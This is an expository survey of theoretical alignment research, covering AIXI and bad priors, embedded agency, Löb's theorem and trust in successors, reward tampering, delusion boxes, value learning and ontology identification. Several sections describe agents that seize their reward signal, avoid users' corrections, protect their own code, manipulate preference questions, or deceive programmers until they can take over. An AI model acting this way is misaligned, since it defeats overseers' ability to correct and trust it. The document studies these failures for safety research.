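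A single bit that doesn't fit would rule out the pattern permanently. The longer program needed six bits of evidence to offset its six extra bits of length.

Solomonoff's method does this with every program at once. No computer can carry it out exactly, partly because no algorithm can tell which programs will stop producing output. In theory, though, if some program generates the sequence without using chance, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length.

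Hutter extended the method to an agent that acts. At each step *t* the agent takes an action *aₜ* and receives a percept *eₜ*, which consists of an observation and a reward *rₜ*. A hypothesis is now a program *p* that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Write *e*₁:ₘ for the percepts from step 1 to step *m*, and ℓ(*p*) for the length of *p*. The weight of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

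$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal machine that runs the programs, which amounts to a choice of programming language. If *m* is the last step that matters, AIXI's action at step *t* is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

This is Shannon's tree with the world in place of the opponent. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each max picks the agent's best response.

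A machine with two levers shows how the formula works. Suppose two hypotheses remain. In both, the left lever always pays 0.4. In the shorter program the right lever never pays, and in the other program, which is one bit longer, it always pays 1. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓. With one pull left, the left lever is worth 0.4 and the right one about 0.33, so AIXI pulls left. With two pulls left, starting on the left is worth at most 0.8. Starting on the right reveals which program is correct, and AIXI can then use the better lever:

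$$\tfrac13(1+1)+\tfrac23(0+0.4)\approx 0.93$$

AIXI tries the right lever even though it expects a poor result. It explores whenever its prior (its starting weights) makes exploring look worthwhile, and this dependence on the prior can also make it fail badly.

### Measuring intelligence, and priors that ruin it

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg used the same ingredients to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

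$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi$$

where ν runs over all computable environments, *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and *V* is the discounted reward that π can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Simple environments dominate. Earning 0.9 in an environment with a 3-bit program adds about 0.11 to the score, while earning 0.9 in one with a 10-bit program adds less than 0.001.

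AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this sum. A lookup table that stores AIXI's choices for enough early steps can score arbitrarily close to it, since discounting makes the later steps negligible. Soares and Fallenstein considered the measure the right type of formalisation but objected that it counts only the rewards an agent observes, so an agent could score well by seizing control of its reward signal.

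In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) identified a more basic problem with AIXI. They proved that the wrong choice of programming language can make it follow almost any policy, however foolish, whereas Solomonoff's predictions barely depend on the language.

Take a computable policy π and an ordinary universal prior ξ. Now add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call such a place hell, and call the resulting prior dogmatic:

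$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so the probability of hell stays at 1/(1+ε). Departing from π yields no reward if hell is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. AIXI will therefore follow π if the expected value of doing so is greater than ε.

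With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure of hell, and no departure can be worth more than 0.09. An agent with the dogma "always pull left" would therefore keep collecting 0.4 a pull and never learn what the right lever does. If the task were instead to predict bits and π got only every third one right, AIXI with this prior would score ⅓, worse than guessing at random.

The intelligence measure has the same weakness. AIXI built on one language can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another language. In some languages, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy for a choice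 the rival doesn't make. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike also gave a prior under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, takes no action at all.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the languages behind them should count as unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural language. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen language and a standard one. But with ε = 0.1, running a standard program on the dogmatic machine takes only four extra bits. In the other direction, the dogma lengthens the translator mainly by a description of π, which is tiny for a policy like doing nothing. The proposal also leaves open which language should be the standard.

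AIXI's underlying fault is that it doesn't explore enough to correct its prior. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may stay wrong forever about the ones it avoids. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap, after which every action is optimal because none makes a difference. BayesExp also has to take actions that it predicts are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that looks far enough ahead can avoid this dilemma in some environments, such as Markov decision processes in which it can always get back to any state. The real world isn't one of them, since some mistakes are permanent.

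### When the agent is part of its world

AIXI interacts with its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the problems that arise when the agent is part of its environment. Such an agent's model of the world has to fit within the world, so it can't include every detail. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical object.

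AIXI's hypotheses are, roughly, worlds that a program could simulate. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of these hypotheses contains AIXI. If a robot running something like AIXI found wire cutters next to its own processor, it could predict what its camera would show after cutting the wires. But AIXI evaluates each action as if it will make the best available choice at every later step, so it cannot represent damage to the process that makes those choices.

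An obvious repair is to use Solomonoff's method to predict the agent's actions along with the rest of the history. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. They considered a very simple environment in which each action is a single bit and the reward is a copy of that bit. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule.

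The failure is partly technical, because some programs stop producing output and the probabilities that Solomonoff's method gives to the possible next bits can then add up to less than one. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to one, it eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to environments that involve chance. They also point out that an adversary chose the troublesome actions in their proof, and that joint AIXI might never choose them itself. The result therefore removes a guarantee but does not show that the agent would misbehave.

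Researchers at MIRI had found a different fix in 2015. They gave the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when two outputs are equally likely. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer counts as false.

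With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can consider hypotheses that include agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because an algorithm can make successive guesses that converge on such an oracle's answers. But the approach still assumes unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

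Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on the oracle. Each of their agents has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones, even when the other agents in that universe are also learning. This condition is hard to meet because each agent's hypotheses must include agents that are modelling it in turn. The oracle makes it possible to include them.

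Self-prediction also changes what the agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Causal decision theory holds the other copy's choice fixed, and defecting then always pays more. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's. If the two make the same choice with probability *q*, then

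$$\text{cooperating is worth } 3q, \qquad \text{defecting is worth } q+5(1-q)=5-4q,$$

and cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7. Soares and Fallenstein had asked what an agent should make of an opponent that matches it only 98% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth 2.94 and defecting 1.08.

That calculation takes *q* as given, so it leaves open Soares and Fallenstein's harder question of what makes two programs alike. Meulemans and colleagues answer that two agents are similar to the extent that their programs can be described more briefly together than separately. They prove that an agent whose prior favours short descriptions always expects some similarity between itself and the rest of its universe. Defenders of causal decision theory will say that this answer still confuses evidence about the other agent with influence over it. An agent that starts out expecting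 others to resemble it could also lose to one that doesn't, at least until it learns otherwise.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of these agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs. Like AIXI's, those beliefs can still be wrong about untried actions. Meulemans and colleagues call their agents an appealing theoretical model for current AI agents, which are also built on networks that predict both actions and observations.

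### Replacing reward with a utility function

An agent inside its world can also be destroyed, and a theory of its goals must specify how much that matters. The question arises even for ordinary AIXI, because some of the programs it uses to model its environment stop producing output. It becomes pressing in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function over complete histories of actions and percepts. The designer then has to decide what utility to assign to a history that ends early.

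Theorists have usually read a break in the output as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. One pays 1 with no risk. The other pays 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. With a weight of 2⁻ᵗ on the reward at step *t*, always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\times 2^{-t}\times 2=\tfrac23.$$

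Another reading is that the hypothesis has failed to make a prediction, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter deal with this ignorance by assuming the worst outcome that the missing part of the history allows. In the example, this rule makes taking the risk the better choice, even though it sounds more cautious. The lowest possible reward is 1, so the risky policy gets at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for as long as the history continues, which gives it a value of 1 + ⅓.

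The two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is zero. If rewards can be negative, an agent under the death reading may prefer to die when it expects a miserable future. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a break in the output usually corresponds to death. The ignorance reading also makes an agent's expected utility easier to approximate, but this convenience doesn't show that the reading captures what a designer wants. A designer could write down every reward correctly and still get the wrong behavior by choosing the wrong reading.

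Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to utility. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and gets utility 1 − 1/*t* for pressing it at step *t*. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. Their utility functions can express far more goals than a sum of rewards can, but they are still defined over the agent's actions and perceptions rather than the state of the world.

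### Trusting a successor

If an agent can rewrite its program or build a better one, its goal is only as secure as its judgment about the replacement. Soares and Fallenstein adopt the novelist Vernor Vinge's principle that nobody can predict in detail what a smarter agent will do. The agent therefore has to base its trust in a smarter successor on how that successor reasons. Since a mistake could be irreversible, they start with agents that demand proof before trusting a successor.

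*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors much like themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. Suppose an agent controls a reactor and takes an action only if a formal system *T* proves the action safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can easily prove that whenever the successor acts, *T* proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it must also infer "the action is safe" from "*T* proves the action safe".

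Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this step. Here □*P* means "*T* proves *P*", where *T* is a system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The theorem is that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself. *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", or □*L* → *P*.

1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves □*L* → *P*, because the two are equivalent.
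2. If *T* proves *L*, it can check that proof, so it also proves □*L*. Together with step 1, this means that it proves *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. Suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Combined with step 2, this gives □*L* → *P*.
4. But □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*, and therefore also proves □*L*.
5. From □*L* and □*L* → *P*, *T* proves *P*.

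So *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If *T* could prove this for every statement, it would prove everything, including 0 = 1. The reactor agent can therefore approve only those actions of its successor that it has already proved safe itself, even though the successor follows the same rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

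Löb's theorem also causes problems for agents that don't search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. Any replacement has to give up something, because the theorem's proof needs only self-reference and a few ordinary assumptions, such as that a reasoner who knows something also knows that it knows it.

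One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. If the parent uses *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. That successor can then approve only something weaker still. A parent with ten such layers of axioms can start a line of ten successors, the last of which can't approve a copy of itself. Each generation is also a weaker reasoner than the one before, whereas self-improvement is meant to produce stronger ones.

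Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid the countdown with a constant, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. The agents aim to keep the reactor safe for the next κ steps, and their system includes a rule that whatever it proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The parent proves that the present step is safe and accepts its successor's reasoning for the following κ − 1 steps, which covers all κ steps. Every generation can then use the same system. However, the parent proves safety only for κ steps, not for all time.

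Benja Fallenstein found another approach, which uses an infinite sequence of formal systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent. This approach depends on an artificial condition in the axioms, and even if a successor's system is consistent, it may still prove false statements.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) reviews this work and shows why agents shouldn't trust their successors too freely. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point and accepts its successors' reasoning without restriction. It can argue that its successor will either press the button or have proved that someone will press it later, and conclude that it can safely leave the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Löb's theorem rules out this argument, but it also rules out harmless ones, so a good solution has to block the first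 and allow the others.

Nik Weaver's solution, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), adds a separate notion of when a statement is assertible, and lets the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to decide whether to accept particular conclusions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite, which is safer but prevents the part that acts from ever improving.

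Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an agent that relies on proof must still assume a prior over environments. A proof that an action is safe in the real world is then no more reliable than that assumption, and so no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This objection applies less to proofs about a successor's program than to proofs about a reactor, although the hardware must still run the program correctly.

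An agent may not need proof to trust its successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent could be 99.9% confident in its successor without proving anything. But Soares and Fallenstein had warned that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics, so whether an agent avoids them depends on how it assigns its probabilities.

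Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility, and most versions of these agents would want to change themselves in some situations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10. An ordinary agent would then refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent judges every choice by the probabilities it started with, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

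Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is easy and assumes only that the agent's results depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. But this agent settles every future action in advance, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

A more realistic agent decides each action when the time comes, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, the expected value of red is $4 and that of green is $2. It may therefore settle on red, even though it would gain by rewriting itself to press green. Demski and colleagues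 prove that this kind of agent has no incentive to modify itself, but only by assuming that such cases don't occur. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and describe their results as sketches.

Coding agents that rewrite their own code already exist, and they rely on tests instead of proofs. They produce a tree of modified versions and favour those that score higher on programming benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so they judge a version by how well its descendants perform. This better predicts which line of agents will become good at programming, but it doesn't test whether later versions keep the first one's goal.

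## Goals about the world instead of the agent's observations

AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with utility functions, but these still depend only on the agent's actions and perceptions. Neither formula has a term for things in the world that a designer might want, such as diamonds. If the agent finds an easier way to produce the same observations, it will therefore prefer that way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops driving because it has discovered a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

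Punishing this behavior doesn't change the goal. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable agent would respond by deceiving and placating its programmers until it was strong enough to take over the channel.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled the problem with a delusion box, an imaginary device between the environment and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can submit a program that the device runs on the environment's output before the agent observes the result. They asked which of four AIXI-like agents with different utility functions would use the box.

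| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, where observations define the goal | Yes, if faking the observations takes fewer steps |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Yes, to replace the world with a predictable sequence |
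| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses it can rule out | Not consistently, because the output of its own program teaches it little |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let *p* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box once

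$$p > pr + (1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5, but about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent sometimes needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it could fake the right observations in three steps but would need ten to reach the goal honestly, it will choose faking when the probability that this works is above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

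Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. This is because the box already supplies the maximum reward, and only a change to the code can interrupt that reward.

Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" with "arguments", and Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs. The result about reward is hard to dispute, since the box supplies exactly what the agent maximises. The result about knowledge is weaker because it covers an agent that already knows the true environment, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

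They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard objected that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a remedy that works for goals they choose themselves. An agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to make diamond, or to avoid taking things apart to learn from them.

### Uncertainty about the utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the reward with a set of candidate utility functions, each of which scores a complete history of actions and observations. Write *h* for a complete history and *h*₍<*t*₎ for what has happened so far. The agent chooses

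$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<t},a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The inner sum scores a history by averaging over the candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability given that history. The outer sum averages over the histories that might follow the action. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, and the drone updates its probabilities when it learns the customer's location.

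A history in which the agent programmed a delusion box differs from one in which it made diamond, even if the later observations are identical. A utility function over histories can therefore score them differently.

The formula moves much of the difficulty into *P*(*U* | *h*), the rule for learning which utility function is right. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that manipulate this learning process. Suppose a workshop robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want diamond or glass. A day's work is worth 1 if the owner wants diamond and gets it, 3 if the owner wants glass and gets it, and 0 if the robot makes the wrong thing. The robot can ask the owner a plain question, or a leading one that always gets the answer "glass".

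- The plain question is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.
- If the learning rule takes every answer at face value, the leading question is worth 3, so the robot asks it.
- If the rule recognises that the leading question reveals nothing, the probabilities stay at one half. Making glass is then worth 1.5, and the plain question is better.

A safe rule treats answers as evidence about a fact the robot can't change. The designer has to supply that rule, including how much to trust each kind of answer, because the robot never observes the true utility function and so can't check the rule against it.

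Dewey's utility functions still take actions and observations as input. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is enough in principle, because if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer can reward the agent only while its history matches that policy. But a designer who could write down such a policy would usually find it easier to program the agent to follow it.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

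An agent can also tamper with the program that computes its reward. Suppose its reward function pays 1 per diamond, and it can either make five diamonds or rewrite the function to pay 100 for nothing. A standard agent adds up the rewards it will receive, so it prefers 100 to 5. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the agent should instead use its present reward function to judge every future state. By that standard, rewriting the function is worth 0 and making diamonds is worth 5. If *θₜ* stands for the reward function in force at step *t* and *k* is the present step, the change is from

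$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t)\quad\text{to}\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k).$$

Everitt and colleagues analysed this idea by drawing the causal links between an agent's actions, the world, the reward function and the rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a causal path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its rewards.

A grid world illustrates the designs. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

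| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Judges by the present function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Judges by the present function and ignores later changes to it | Lets the user correct it, then gathers diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended function | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds |

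The agent that plans for changes avoids the user because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks. The agent that ignores changes plans as if it would always follow its current reward function, so it expects to lose nothing by being corrected. For the same reason, it does nothing to protect that function from accidents.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not later reward functions. For the agent that plans for changes, a correction must reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might provoke a correction to learn from the user's reaction.

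Agents that learn the intended reward function have a reason to seek more information about it, which could include forcibly interrogating the user. In another design, the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This removes the benefit of manipulating the user, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

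None of these designs supplies a good reward function, and none prevents an agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera, and a function that counts diamonds in the image gives reward for the pictures.

Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world. If an agent has taped a picture over its camera, its model includes the picture and still contains an empty floor. This approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

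A harder requirement is that the utility function must be able to read the model. In a simple example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed.

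### Diamond in three models of physics

The diamond-maker faces the same problem, which is called ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of basic things it contains. The article *Ontology identification* tries to define diamond for an agent whose ontology changes as its understanding of physics improves.

Suppose the agent's first model treats atoms as indivisible units. It stores each atom as a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is 6, so a carbon atom inside a diamond looks like this:

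$$6:\ [6,\,6,\,6,\,6]$$

A program can measure diamond by counting such entries, and in this model the definition works.

The agent then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model lists those particles and has no objects of type 6. The old program searches the list, finds nothing and returns 0 for every possible future, so no plan is better than any other. People would repair the definition by saying that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, but no general formula produces that repair. It also requires deciding whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but bonds in the same way, because the old definition didn't distinguish between them.

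The repair also fails in a model built from quantum fields, where protons are patterns in the fields and the model has no list of them to search. The state of the world can also be a superposition in which an atom has four carbon neighbours in one part and three in another. Whether the atom is bonded to exactly four carbon atoms then has no single answer until someone decides how to weigh the parts. *Diamond maximizer* does not specify how to do this.

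Forbidding the agent to change its physics would be worse. If it can consider only universes of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of quantum experiments is that a gigantic computer made of such atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer. An agent that believed in quantum physics but cared only about indivisible carbon would behave the same way.

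The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it can't find them there, for the same reason it can't find diamonds.

A practical system would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics, because it would keep switching to more efficient models of the same things. One proposal is to restrict the system's hypotheses to a causal language that people know how to search. A program could then search the model for diamond, either by its structure or as the usual cause of pictures of diamonds, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. This works only if the best explanation in that language represents the world directly, rather than simulating another program that does.

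### Translating a utility function

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave a method for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. Both models have finitely many hidden states, and they share the same actions and observations. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction. Good maps let either model stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. The method adds up all the mismatches and searches for the maps that minimise the total.

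In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map that the search found was, after rounding:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
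| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states in its column. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still heads for the right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand in the third position, the new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, which is reasonable, though a person might have wanted something else.

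De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is impractical for large models. Even in this tiny example, the search found several local optima, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

A more basic limit is that φ has to describe every new state as a mixture of old ones. If the old model lacked some kind of thing, the method gives that thing the value of whatever it behaves most like. The method would therefore determine the status of carbon-14 from how its atoms behave, even if the designer cared about something else.

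### The pointers problem

Human goals are defined in terms of the model in a person's head. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people care about latent variables, such as other people's happiness. Their models use these variables to explain what they see, but they don't observe the variables directly.

Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without the genocide, although they would much prefer the world without it. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI trained only on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value, and would treat suffering that nobody noticed as acceptable.

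More careful rankings would help only partly. A person may never have estimated the thing they care about, and all the available evidence may leave it uncertain. Their concept of it may also match nothing in the AI's model or in reality, as when someone wants to please the ghosts of their ancestors. The designer needs a way to specify what that concept refers to, if anything.

### Natural latents

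In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains enough information to determine a given concept. Suppose a jeweller saws a stone in two and sends the halves to laboratories in different cities. Alice thinks in terms of whether the stone is diamond or glass, while Bob uses some unfamiliar theory of matter. They make the same predictions about the two laboratories' results, *X*₁ and *X*₂.

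Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, the results from one laboratory tell us nothing more about the results from the other.
- **Redundancy:** either set of results is enough to determine Λ.

"Diamond or glass" satisfies both if the material is the only thing that links the results and each laboratory can identify it with certainty.

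Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact case takes only a few lines. Let *M* be the variable Bob uses to explain why the results are related, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *M*. By redundancy, Alice can compute Λ from either set of results:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Given *M*, *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are therefore independent, but they are also always equal. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so *M* fixes the value of Λ. Bob's theory must therefore contain enough information to tell diamond from glass, however strange the theory is.

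They also prove the converse. If Alice's variable Λ satisfies mediation and she has this guarantee whatever variable Bob uses, then Λ must be a natural latent. Bob could use either laboratory's full results as *M*, so each laboratory's results alone must determine Λ.

The theorem still applies when there are small errors. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment. Both batches usually give the same answer, unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's answer. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

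Diamond is a promising candidate for a natural latent, because any small piece of a crystal reveals its structure. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where every sizeable region gives the same reading and the detailed motions in distant regions are otherwise unrelated. They also note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. This suggests that many ordinary concepts are natural in a similar sense, though it doesn't show they meet these exact conditions.

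The theorem proves that a translation exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find those concepts inside an AI's model, and the translation could be very hard to compute. For example, if Bob's variable is a laboratory's raw results, translating them into "diamond or glass" means doing the whole analysis of the stone. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

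The assumptions also fit some human goals better than others. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe and on the probabilities of the results, but a useful AI will often predict better than the person it serves. Many probability distributions have no natural latent. If someone briefly feels pain and never mentions it, there may not be two separate parts of the world that each reveal it, so redundancy can fail for something many people care about.

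Even a very accurate translation may not be safe to optimise. If it misclassifies one stone in ten thousand, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.0015 bits, which is tiny by the theorem's measure. But that figure describes the stones that exist now. An agent trying to make as much "diamond" as possible could mass-produce any easily made material that the translation wrongly classifies as diamond.

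## Goals defined through what people do or would decide

Natural latents might one day help a designer find "diamond" inside a machine's model of the world, but only if the designer can say what the machine should look for. A designer who can't say this could instead specify how to obtain the goal from people. The machine could infer the goal from what people do, or the designer could define it as whatever people would conclude after ideal reflection.

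### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes observed behavior optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behavior given a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies which reward functions make a given policy optimal and gives three algorithms for finding one.

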